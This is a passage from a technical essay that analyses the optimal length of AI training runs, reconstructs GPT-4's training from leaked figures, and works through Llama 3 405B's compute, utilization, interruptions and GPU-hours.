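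A still lower estimate comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which puts gains in the core learning algorithm at about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the switch to the transformer. The timing model should use a higher figure, because a lab that waits also gets better data and better-optimized software. The same post describes nanochat, a small language model that cost $73 to train and matches OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Hardware and software together cut the cost about 600-fold in seven years, which is a rate of 0.91 per year and gives a best length of 13 months (calculated). Because nanochat is very small, this is weak evidence about frontier runs.

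The next table keeps hardware progress at 1.35x a year and varies only the software rate. The last two columns are calculations.

| Software progress per year | Source of the rate | Best run length | Effective compute of a three-month run, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 21 months | 33% |
| 2x | Low end of Ho's interval | 12.1 months | 53% |
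| 3x | Epoch AI, 2025 | 8.6 months | 67% |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 4.6 months | 92% |
| 50x | High end of Ho's interval | 2.8 months | 99.9% |

### How much a shorter run gives up

The last column of the table comes from dividing F(L) by its value at the peak, H / (g × e):

share of maximum = gL × exp(1 − gL)

For a three-month run with the 2025 inputs, gL is 1.399 × 0.25 = 0.35, and the formula gives 0.35 × exp(0.65), or 67%. Other lengths, again with the 2025 inputs, give these results:

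| Run length | Share of maximum effective compute (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 2 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Any run between 5.2 and 13.1 months long gets at least 90% of the maximum effective compute, so a lab gains little by aiming for exactly 8.6 months. A lab that prefers a three-month run can match the best run's effective compute by spending 49% more.

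In the round example of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 8.6 months needs about 11,100 accelerators. A three-month run with the same deadline would need 31,700 of the same chips for the same compute. But it would start 5.6 months later, when a dollar buys 15% more computing speed and better algorithms have cut the compute required by 40%. The lab would therefore pay only as much as 16,500 of the original chips would have cost. All of these figures are calculations.

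The timing model is much better at ruling out very long runs than at explaining short ones. A two-year run achieves less than half of what the same money could have, but 90 days, a common length for recent large runs, is much shorter than the optimum on the 2025 inputs. If software improves 10x a year, a 90-day run gets within 8% of the maximum, but the optimum is still 4.6 months, so labs that stop at three must have reasons the model doesn't include.

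### Do the assumptions hold?

**Chips still have value after the run.** The timing model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique that came out of a 2023 mentorship program with Epoch AI's researchers, argues that a company can keep using the chips afterwards or rent them out. Buying them shortly before the deadline would then waste much less money than the model implies.

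The objection is easy to put into the formula. Suppose that chips lose value at a rate r per year, and that the lab sells them at the end or moves them to other work. The run then costs only the value lost, and effective compute per dollar is proportional to:

L × exp(−gL) / (1 − exp(−rL))

If r is very large, the chips are soon worthless and the best length is still 1/g. But if r is less than 2g, the expression has no peak and keeps rising as the run gets shorter. With the 2025 inputs, chips would have to lose 94% of their value in a year for there to be a best run length (calculated).

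Real chips lose value far more slowly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, across five designs from NVIDIA's V100 onwards. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100s, which were released in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* is more pessimistic, arguing that resale prices do not support a useful life of five or six years, and that the potential buyers of used chips are largely the same companies as the potential sellers, because a buyer needs power, cooling and networking. Even so, a chip that lasts three or four years has most of its life left after an eight-month run.

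The objection is correct, then, but it makes the best run shorter. A limit of 8.6 months still stands as an upper bound.

**Chips can be rented.** A lab that rents pays only for the hours it uses. If its run needs a small fraction of the capacity on the market, it should wait as long as it can and then train very briefly on a very large number of GPUs. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their formula does not apply in that case, but say that they are interested in the largest runs, and that the companies behind them, such as Google and Meta, usually own their hardware.

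Renting, like resale value, favors shorter runs, but the supply of chips also limits how short they can be. Finishing the round-number example in one day would take about 2.9 million accelerators (calculated). The largest data center that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Late that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, which makes large rentals easier to find but does not put millions of chips on one fast network. Training also cannot spread over an unlimited number of chips, as the 2023 critique notes.

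New chips come out every one to two years, and most training runs take less time than that, so the critique concludes that a lab usually gains no better hardware by delaying its start. Performance per dollar did improve unevenly in Epoch AI's price data. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

Sevilla and colleagues expected jumps to change the best length by a few months but not the main conclusion, and the newer rates support this. If software improves 3x a year, the best length is 10.9 months with no hardware progress and 6.7 months with hardware doubling every year (both calculated). The range is narrow because software makes up most of g.

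A lab that knows when a new chip will arrive can compare starting now with waiting for it. At the end of 2025, GB200s delivered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of H100s. Counting hardware alone, a lab with a deadline a year away should have been willing to wait up to 5.2 months for GB200s (calculated). But the lab has to know the date. According to the critique, members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and software progress are too hard to predict for researchers to plan around. Sevilla and colleagues expect uncertainty to discourage labs from committing money to long projects, which would shorten runs further.

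Deadlines are not fixed, since a lab can often let a run continue for another month if the results are still improving. Sevilla and colleagues answer that competition has the same effect as a fixed deadline. Many labs start runs at different times, and among those that finish in a given quarter, the lab whose run was closest to the best length will have used the most compute, assuming the labs have similar budgets.

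A stronger reply is that the result does not need a deadline. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, derived it in 1999 for astronomers with a fixed calculation to finish and a fixed sum to spend on a computer. Let W be the time that the job would take on today's hardware, and s the time that the researchers wait before buying. Then:

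time to finish = s + W × exp(−gs)

Setting the slope to zero gives W × exp(−gs) = 1/g. The left side is the length of the job once it has started, so a job that is worth delaying should again run for 1/g. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as the astronomers assumed, 1/g is 26 months. In their example, a job that would take 41.2 months on a current machine finishes 3.25 months sooner if the researchers wait a year and then buy a new one. *Simulations* (2012) presents the same calculation as a race between a group that starts at once and a group that waits for a faster computer.

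With the 2025 inputs, a lab planning a training run that would take 24 months from today would finish soonest by waiting 8.8 months to start. The run would then take 8.6 months and finish 6.6 months earlier than if it had started today. For a 12-month run, the best delay is 2.9 months, which saves only about two weeks. A run that would take less than 8.6 months finishes soonest if the lab starts it immediately (all figures calculated).

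## 2023: reconstructing the GPT-4 run from reported figures

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, the number of chips it trained on or the length of the run. The company's technical report gave competition and safety as the reasons. Outsiders have had to reconstruct the run from leaks.

### The SemiAnalysis account

Most of the figures in circulation come from Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which SemiAnalysis published on July 10, 2023. The article's free opening attributes the information to "many sources" without naming any. The rest is behind a paywall, but The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports that the details soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin.

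Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, reproduces a Twitter thread with these figures:

- about 25,000 A100s, running for 90 to 100 days
- an MFU of 32 to 36%
- training compute of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for any one token
- about 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeated text each time

GPT-4 has fewer active parameters than total parameters because it is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Each token passes through two experts and about 55 billion shared parameters, for a total of about 277 billion active parameters.

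The public evidence is therefore a copy of a trade newsletter that relied on anonymous sources. The thread also includes guesses, such as a theory that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand, and at least one error. It gives the forward pass for one token as 560 TFLOP, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters come to 0.56 TFLOP.

According to the thread, the low MFU was partly due to a very large number of failures, each of which forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy of the model. The thread's "MFU" therefore corresponds to U, the whole-run utilization.

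### Checking the figures against each other

With the middle of each reported range, the hardware figures give:

25,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The low ends of both ranges give 1.94 × 10²⁵ and the high ends 2.43 × 10²⁵, so the reported total fits comfortably. A second count uses only the model and its data. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the 6ND formula is the number of active parameters:

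6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two calculations agree to within 1%. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times as much.

All the inputs come from the same thread, and some may have been derived from the others, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate sources. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives 35.4% for 90 days and 31.9% for 100 days, which is almost exactly the reported MFU range. Someone may have calculated the compute from the parameters and tokens, and then the MFU from the compute. In that case, the hardware calculation would match that compute total whatever number of chips was assumed.

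We can still test whether the resulting utilization is believable. With 15,000 A100s, utilization would have been 53 to 59%. NVIDIA's engineers reached 54% on A100s in a benchmark, but a full-length run with frequent failures would be unlikely to match that. If the GPT-4 run lasted 95 days and utilization was between 30 and 45%, OpenAI needed between 18,700 and 28,000 A100s (calculated).

The thread's reported cost of $63 million, at about $1 per A100-hour, implies 63 million GPU-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 A100s. That is slightly longer than the reported run, but the hourly price is approximate, so the small mismatch is not significant.

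In March 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave some support for the model's size when he said that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and had required several trillion tokens, AIwire (2024) reported. But C depends on the number of active parameters, which can differ between models with the same total. Two weeks before the SemiAnalysis article, The Decoder reported a rumor from George Hotz, a programmer and startup founder, that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. If each token used two of the eight, there would be 440 billion active parameters and the compute would be 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (calculated).

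Inflection AI, a rival developer, reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which allows another rough check. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least the 10²⁵ FLOP that Inflection reported for the model's predecessor, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more (calculated). However, Inflection may have relied on its own estimate of GPT-4's compute.

### Was it 25,000 chips, 20,000 or 10,000?

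Even an accurate FLOP total would not determine the number of chips, because fewer chips could do the same work by running longer. For example, 10,000 A100s at 40% utilization would complete 1.97 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months (calculated), close to the reported total.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had this problem with many models in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They based their cost estimates on chip-hours because they could estimate those more often and more reliably than either the number of chips or the training time.

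The table compares the numbers in circulation for GPT-4. The utilization column shows what each would require to reach 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| A100s | Run length | Utilization required (calculated) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 90–100 days | 32–35% | Leaked 2023 article, in Thompson's copy |
| 20,000 | 90–100 days | 40–44% | A 2024 article from the same firm |
| 10,000 | 199 days | 40% (assumed, to find the run length) | Online discussion |

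The middle row comes from *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), which repeats the figures of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 90 to 100 days but gives a cluster size of about 20,000 A100s. The smaller cluster would have needed a utilization of about 42%, which is high for a run with so many restarts, though Google had reported an MFU of 46% for PaLM. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of SemiAnalysis's two cluster sizes is more accurate.

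Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, and their multipliers for the rest of the server and the network raise this to about $30,600 per chip, so the total corresponds to about 26,000 A100s (calculated). This is not separate evidence for the larger cluster, because they calculated the $800 million by multiplying a price by an assumed number of chips.

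Their other estimate for GPT-4, $40 million, covers electricity and the value that the hardware lost during training. It depends on chip-hours, so it would be nearly the same if 10,000 chips had run 2.5 times as long. The purchase price would have been lower, at about $310 million for 10,000 A100s (calculated).

Dates are a better way to separate the possibilities. Cottier and colleagues say GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. With 10,000 A100s at 40% utilization, OpenAI would have needed to start between mid-January and mid-February. Thompson lists a May start, which fits a run of 90 to 100 days, but cites no source for it and may have worked backwards from the leaked run length. An earlier start was possible because OpenAI had finished training the previous model, GPT-3.5, in early 2022. The 10,000 figure has the least support of the three and may describe the cluster before OpenAI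 expanded it.

Epoch AI's current entry for GPT-4 gives a "low-precision" estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lists no number of chips. Epoch AI calculated the estimate from the training hardware and duration. OpenAI published neither, so the estimate must also rest on reported figures and does little to confirm them independently. The alternative is to infer compute from benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found that this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its researchers used a much wider range for GPT-4, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, when they simulated training on different GPUs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*.

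### The same run on newer chips

A 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run is a convenient workload for comparing chip generations, whatever hardware OpenAI used. The next table gives the number of accelerators needed to complete it in 95 days and in 30. The A100's utilization is the midpoint of the leaked range. For the H100, Patel and Nishball report an MFU of 40% in 16-bit arithmetic and up to 35% in FP8 on trillion-parameter runs. The 40% utilization for the GB200's GPUs is an assumption.

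| Accelerator and format | Utilization | Needed for 95 days (calculated) | Needed for 30 days (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 34% | 24,100 | 76,400 |
| H100, BF16 | 40% | 6,500 | 20,500 |
| H100, FP8 | 35% | 3,700 | 11,700 |
| Blackwell GPU in GB200, BF16 | 40% | 2,600 | 8,100 |

The last row comes to 36 NVL72 racks for the 95-day run and 113 for the 30-day run. Blackwell GPUs also come in eight-GPU servers, under the name B200, with a slightly lower peak. *Nvidia Revs AI Engine* gives the B200 a dense 8-bit peak of 4.5 PFLOP/s, which implies 2.25 PFLOP/s in BF16. The 95-day run would take about 2,800 B200s.

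The counts in the H100 rows are somewhat low because they use MFU instead of whole-run utilization. If failures take up a tenth of the elapsed time, the run needs 7,200 H100s rather than 6,500. The 30-day figure for A100s is probably too low as well. According to The Decoder, utilization in Epoch AI's simulation fell sooner on older GPUs as training runs grew. A cluster of 76,400 A100s would therefore be unlikely to sustain 34% utilization. The same simulation indicated that even the GTX 580, a gaming card that researchers used for a well-known image-recognition model in 2012, could have handled a run of GPT-4's size.

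The leaked thread also includes an estimate for newer hardware: 8,192 H100s would take about 55 days. Finishing in that time would require 56% of the H100's BF16 peak or 28% of its FP8 peak (calculated). On the table's assumptions, the same cluster would take 77 days in BF16 or 44 in FP8, so the thread's estimate is believable only if some or all of the training used 8-bit arithmetic.

NVIDIA claimed a larger advantage for Blackwell than the table shows. The company said that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would take 8,000 Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) or 2,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to a report carried by Yole Group. To complete GPT-4's compute in 95 days, the Hopper GPUs would need 32% utilization and the Blackwell GPUs 51%, measured against their BF16 peaks (calculated). The fourfold reduction in GPUs is well above the 2.5-fold difference between those peaks. NVIDIA also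 advertised a fourfold speedup for a model of this size on 32,000 GPUs, and attributed it to faster networking and a new unit for FP8 arithmetic.

Measured gains have been smaller. In an industry benchmark of language-model training, NVIDIA found that a Blackwell GPU was twice as fast as a Hopper GPU and about 12 times as fast as an A100. In a later Llama 3.1 405B benchmark, NVIDIA reported a speedup of up to 3.2 times over Hopper, but the Blackwell GPUs used 4-bit arithmetic and the Hopper GPUs used 8-bit. Dividing the table's 6,500 H100s by these two speedups gives 2,000 to 3,200 Blackwell GPUs for the 95-day run. The range is rough because the benchmarks used other models and number formats. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, caution that comparing the two generations is less simple than NVIDIA suggests, and the problems they examine include the GB200's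 unreliability.

Larger clusters have increased training capacity even more than faster chips have. Patel and Nishball calculated in 2024 that 100,000 H100s could train GPT-4 in four days using FP8. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days of the original run. That rate is equivalent to about 186,000 of the GB200's GPUs at 40% utilization (calculated). It is for many runs sharing the site, so a single run could not necessarily use every chip and finish in 31 hours.

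## 2024: Llama 3 405B worked through from published figures

Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024 and published far more about its training than OpenAI did for GPT-4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size, the number of training tokens, the number and speed of the GPUs, and a record of failures during training. A separate model card gives the GPU-hours, so readers can estimate that total from the paper's figures and compare it with the one Meta reports.

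The model is also called Llama 3.1 405B, the name NVIDIA uses for its benchmark. It is dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters, so N has only one possible value.

### Training compute

C = 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta rounds this to 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 1.8 times the leaked total for GPT-4. Meta's researchers started from this budget and chose a model to fit it. They trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, found the best size at each budget, and fitted a curve for the best number of tokens: D = 0.29 × C^0.53. Extending the curve to the full budget suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla rule.

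The full budget was 3,800 times the largest in the experiments, so the extrapolation is sensitive to the exponent. The constants as printed give only 10.5 trillion tokens, because changing the exponent by 0.01 changes the token count by a factor of 1.8 (both calculated). Meta also found that the loss depended less on the exact split between parameters and tokens as budgets grew, and settled on 405 billion parameters.

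Hardware also had a small influence on N. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's engineers started with 128 layers. The first pipeline stage also had to store the embedding table, and the last had to calculate the output, so the engineers removed one layer from each. In a scaled-down test, the better balance raised throughput by 6.5%. It also saved enough memory to avoid recomputation. With the remaining 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the rule of 12 × width² parameters per layer gives 405.9 billion (calculated).

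Adding the attention term would raise C to 4.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or to 3.95 × 10²⁵ without the masked positions (both calculated).

### Three configurations and their MFU

Meta reports the speed of three arrangements of H100s, all using BF16 arithmetic.

| GPUs | Tokens per sequence | GPU groups working on different text | Sequences per group per update | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
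| 8,192 | 8,192 | 64 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 128 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

Dividing 400 by the H100's dense peak of 989 TFLOP/s gives 40.4%, not 41%, presumably because Meta rounded the speed.

In the first two arrangements, one copy of the model occupies 128 GPUs. The eight GPUs in a server split each matrix between them, and 16 servers form a pipeline. Meta kept the global batch at about 16 million tokens, or 2,048 sequences, when it doubled the number of GPUs. Each copy of the model therefore had half as many sequences to process per update, and the pipeline stages were idle for more of the time.

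Chu and colleagues put this idle time at 5% of computing time with 32 sequences per copy and 12% with 16. Each stage holds eight separate pieces of the model, so the pipeline formula gives similar values of 15 / (8 × 32) = 5.9% with 32 sequences and 15 / (8 × 16) = 11.7% with 16. An increase from 5% to 12% would slow each GPU from 430 to 403 TFLOP/s (calculated), which accounts for nearly all of the measured drop.

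Doubling the GPUs made training 1.86 times as fast. At the measured speeds, training on all 15.6 trillion tokens would take 125 days and 24.5 million GPU-hours on 8,192 GPUs, or 67 days and 26.3 million GPU-hours on 16,384 (calculated). Meta could save 58 days by using 7.5% more GPU time.

NVIDIA's benchmark MFU of 54% is not a realistic target for Meta's run, because it depends on increasing the batch size as GPUs are added. At 16,384 GPUs, the settings in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) would put 59 million tokens in each batch, 3.5 times as many as Meta's (calculated). A batch that large may not train the model proportionally faster.

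Meta used the third arrangement for the last part of pre-training, when it lengthened the sequences in six steps to prepare the model for long documents. A batch of 16 million tokens holds only 128 sequences of the full length. Meta split each sequence among 16 GPUs, which then had to exchange data in every layer. In tests on about 8,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues found that this exchange took 7.64% of elapsed time, and that about two-thirds of that time was spent waiting for the slowest GPU.

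The waiting came from uneven work. Meta masked unrelated documents in the same sequence from each other, so a GPU with part of one long document had to compare many more positions than a GPU with several short ones. The slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest.

The weather had a smaller effect. Throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds.

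### The predicted run and the model card

At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the cluster's total speed is:

16,384 × 400 × 10¹² = 6.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Dividing C by this gives 5.78 million seconds, or 67 days. Multiplying the time in hours by 16,384 gives 26.3 million GPU-hours.

Meta lists the actual GPU time in a model card that covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, which appears on the page for the smallest, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*. The entry for the 405-billion-parameter model is 30.84 million H100-hours, equal to 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The whole-run utilization is:

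U = 3.79 × 10²⁵ / (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) = 34.5%

Meta therefore used 4.5 million (17%) more GPU-hours than predicted from the speed of its GPUs. The difference equals 11.5 days on the full cluster.

The 39.3 million GPU-hours in the card's opening text are the total for the three models, but they are easy to mistake for the largest model's figure. That mistake gives a run of 100 days and a utilization of 27% (calculated).

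The 78-day figure is also only converted from GPU-hours. Chu and colleagues report that Meta increased the number of GPUs in steps during pre-training, so the calendar time must have been longer. For example, if Meta had trained on the first tenth of the tokens with 8,192 GPUs, the predicted time would have been 73 days instead of 67, for almost the same number of GPU-hours (calculated).

### Why the run did not last 54 days

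Many descriptions of Llama 3 give its training time as 54 days, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about network faults. That figure is the length of the observation window in Meta's section on reliability, which covers interruptions during a "54-day snapshot period of pre-training".

The arithmetic also rules out a 54-day run. In that time, 16,384 GPUs provide 21.2 million GPU-hours, or 69% of the model card's total (calculated). Finishing in 54 days would have required a whole-run utilization of 50% (calculated), but Meta's highest MFU was 43%, before any allowance for stoppages. Chu and colleagues write that the run lasted several months, and Meta's engineers describe training on 16,000 GPUs "over a period of months" in @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024).

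Raising MFU from 41% to 44% would have shortened this run's predicted 67 days by about five (calculated). The same engineers say that a gain of a few percentage points in efficiency would save months of training time, which is an exaggeration for this run.

### What stopped the training

Meta counted 466 interruptions in the 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. All the GPUs work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart.

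The next table groups Meta's 18 listed causes. The group totals and percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts, such as network cards and power supplies | 21 | 5% |
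| Unknown (communication timeouts) | 7 | 2% |

Meta gives a lower share for GPUs, 58.7%, because of an error in its table. The table lists 148 cases of faulty GPUs, the largest single cause, as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The count is probably correct, since the 18 counts add up to 419. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* repeats the 30.1%.

GPUs were much less reliable than the CPUs in the same servers. Each of Meta's servers has eight GPUs and two CPUs, so the job used about 4,096 CPUs, yet CPUs caused only two interruptions. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting a fault, caused six interruptions.

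Despite the interruptions, Meta reports an effective training time above 90%. The window lasted 1,296 hours, so the job lost less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption (calculated). Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other interruptions.

*MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training speed, divides lost time into initial start-up, recovery from faults, and saving checkpoints (the stored copies from which a job restarts). Saving more often leaves less work to repeat after a failure but pauses the GPUs more often.

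Fast storage makes this trade-off easier. Meta's system could write two terabytes a second continuously, and each GPU had at most 4 GB to save, so the largest checkpoint took about 33 seconds (calculated). *MoFa* uses average recovery times of 141 to 307 seconds for three kinds of fault. At 307 seconds each, 466 interruptions would take 40 hours, or 3% of the window (calculated), not counting repeated work and pauses for checkpoints. Meta's "above 90%" is consistent with this estimate, but the true figure could have been 91% or 96%.

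### From MFU to whole-run utilization

Multiplying the MFU of 40.4% by an effective training time of 90% gives a U of 36.4%, which raises the prediction from 26.3 million to 29.2 million GPU-hours. Meta's effective training time was above 90%, so stoppages account for at most 2.9 million of the missing 4.5 million GPU-hours, assuming that the 54 days were typical of the whole run.

The slower speed of the long-sequence stage explains very little. Meta used about 800 billion tokens in that stage, and processing them at 380 TFLOP/s instead of 400 adds only 70,000 GPU-hours.

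How Meta counted the 800 billion long-sequence tokens matters more. Its paper describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens in sequences of about 8,000 tokens, "followed by" a stage with longer sequences. If the 800 billion tokens are not included in the 15.6 trillion, they would add 1.4 million GPU-hours.

Attention could account for some of the gap too. Meta's paper uses 6ND for the training compute, but if its 400 TFLOP/s includes attention operations, C must include them as well. For each set of assumptions, the table shows the GPU-hours required and the effective training time that would raise them to the 30.84 million on the model card. All figures in the table are calculated.

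| Assumptions | GPU-hours before stoppages | Effective training time needed to match the card |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion tokens, all at 400 TFLOP/s | 26.3 million | 85% |
| The same, with 800 billion of them at 380 | 26.4 million | 86% |
| 800 billion extra tokens at 380 | 27.7 million | 90% |
| 15.6 trillion tokens, with attention but without masked positions | 27.4 million | 89% |
| 15.6 trillion tokens, with attention in full | 28.5 million | 92% |

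Meta reports more than 90%, so the first two rows cannot be the full explanation, and something besides stoppages and the slower speed must have added to the GPU time. The third row matches the card almost exactly, but this is weak evidence for it because the last row also fits Meta's statement.

The attention term would also be much larger in the long-sequence stage. At 131,072 tokens per sequence, it is 3.25 × 10¹² FLOP per token including masked positions, more than the parameter term. At that rate, the stage's 800 billion tokens would add as many as two million GPU-hours (all calculated). The true addition must be smaller, because most of the six steps used shorter sequences and the masks removed much of the work.

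### What the model card leaves unclear

Meta defines training time in the card only as "the total GPU time required for training each model". That total may or may not include time when GPUs sat idle during repairs, or attempts that Meta abandoned. Meta mentions fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation just before giving the GPU-hours, but doesn't specify whether the total includes them. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP figure, however, covers only pre-training.

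The model card's entries for the two smaller models are a reason for caution about the 34.5% figure. At 15 trillion tokens each, 6ND gives a whole-run utilization of 25% for the 70-billion-parameter model, which took 7.0 million GPU-hours, and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which took 1.46 million. Including attention in full raises these to 29% and 18% (all calculated). Either Meta ran the smaller models much less efficiently, or the card's GPU-hours include work other than pre-training. If they include other work, 34.5% is too low for the largest model's pre-training.

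Reported GPU-hours can also leave out substantial overhead. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run of an open model with 70 billion parameters, excluding failures, downtime, model loading and early performance problems. It estimates that a realistic run, with overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which is 8.8 million GPU-hours (calculated). For 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute and a peak of 989 TFLOP/s per GPU, utilization is 32% by the first count and 21% by the second (calculated). A planner deciding how many chips to reserve needs the 21% figure because it includes the overheads.

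Effective training time varies as much between developers as MFU does. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 97% for ByteDance, which used 9,600 GPUs for three months and detected more than 38,000 explicit failures. The Beam model's training run had a goodput of 77.0% over 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines goodput as the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that the final model kept, so it excludes work the team had to repeat after a failure. Other uses of the cluster took 1.7 of the 21.9 days.

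At Meta's speed of 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the Llama run would have taken 27.1 million GPU-hours with an effective training time of 97%, and 34.2 million with 77% (calculated). Using such a percentage in another estimate requires knowing which losses it covers. Beam's developers counted the slow steps after each restart as a reduction in average MFU, so their goodput does not include that loss. Multiplying goodput by the MFU of steady running would leave out the slow steps. If an average MFU already includes stoppages, multiplying it by goodput would count the stoppages twice.

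### Resizing the cluster

The next table gives the number of H100s needed to repeat the run in 30, 100 or 180 days. The numbers are calculated from G = C / (P × U × T), first with Meta's MFU of 41% in place of U and then with the whole-run utilization of about 35%.

| Planned length | GPUs at 41% | GPUs at 35% | Shortfall from using 41% | Length if the lab orders for 41% but gets 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
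| 30 days | 36,100 | 42,300 | 6,200 | 35 days |
| 100 days | 10,800 | 12,700 | 1,900 | 117 days |
| 180 days | 6,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 211 days |

If the lab uses MFU, it will have 15% too few GPUs, whatever the length of the run. It can order the missing GPUs later or accept a delay of five days for the shortest run and a month for the longest. Either way, it will use about 4.4 million more GPU-hours than it budgeted.

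The lab would also have to round the results to fit whole copies of the model. With Meta's layout, each copy takes 128 GPUs, so 12,700 GPUs would round up to 12,800, enough for 100 copies. But a batch of 2,048 sequences does not divide evenly among 100 copies, so the lab would have to change the batch size slightly or choose a different number of GPUs.

Assuming a fixed utilization of 35% also becomes less accurate as the cluster size moves further from Meta's. The 180-day run needs fewer GPUs than Meta's 8,192-GPU setup, which was 7.5% faster per GPU than the larger one. At that speed, and with the same share of time lost to stoppages, the run would need about 6,600 GPUs (calculated).

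For the 30-day run, the estimate of 42,300 GPUs is instead too low. Meta's whole cluster had about 24,600 GPUs, which would take 52 days at 35% utilization (calculated). A cluster of 42,300 would hold 330 copies of the model, with only about six sequences for each copy per update. By the pipeline formula, idle time would rise from 12% to about 30% of computing time (calculated), so the run would take more than 30 days.

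## Why more accelerators cannot shorten a run without limit

In the formula G = C / (P × U × T), using ten times as many accelerators cuts the training time to a tenth only if C and U stay the same. On a large enough cluster, C rises and U falls. A model's updates have to happen one after another, so extra accelerators can only speed up the work within each update. The lab can give them more text to process per update, which eventually wastes compute, or divide the same text more finely, which leaves chips waiting for data. Larger clusters also break down more often.

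### The minimum run length

Each update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced, so no two updates can run side by side. This gives every run a minimum length:

T ≥ number of updates × shortest possible time per update

The number of updates is D / B, where D is the number of training tokens and B is the global batch size in tokens. With a batch of 16 million tokens, Llama 3 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens would take 975,000 updates. Meta used smaller batches early in the run, which raised the total to about 1.2 million. Finishing that many updates in 30 days leaves 2.2 seconds for each, compared with 0.5 seconds for a week and 0.07 seconds for a day. On Meta's 16,384 GPUs, a full-size update took about six seconds. These update counts and times are all calculated.

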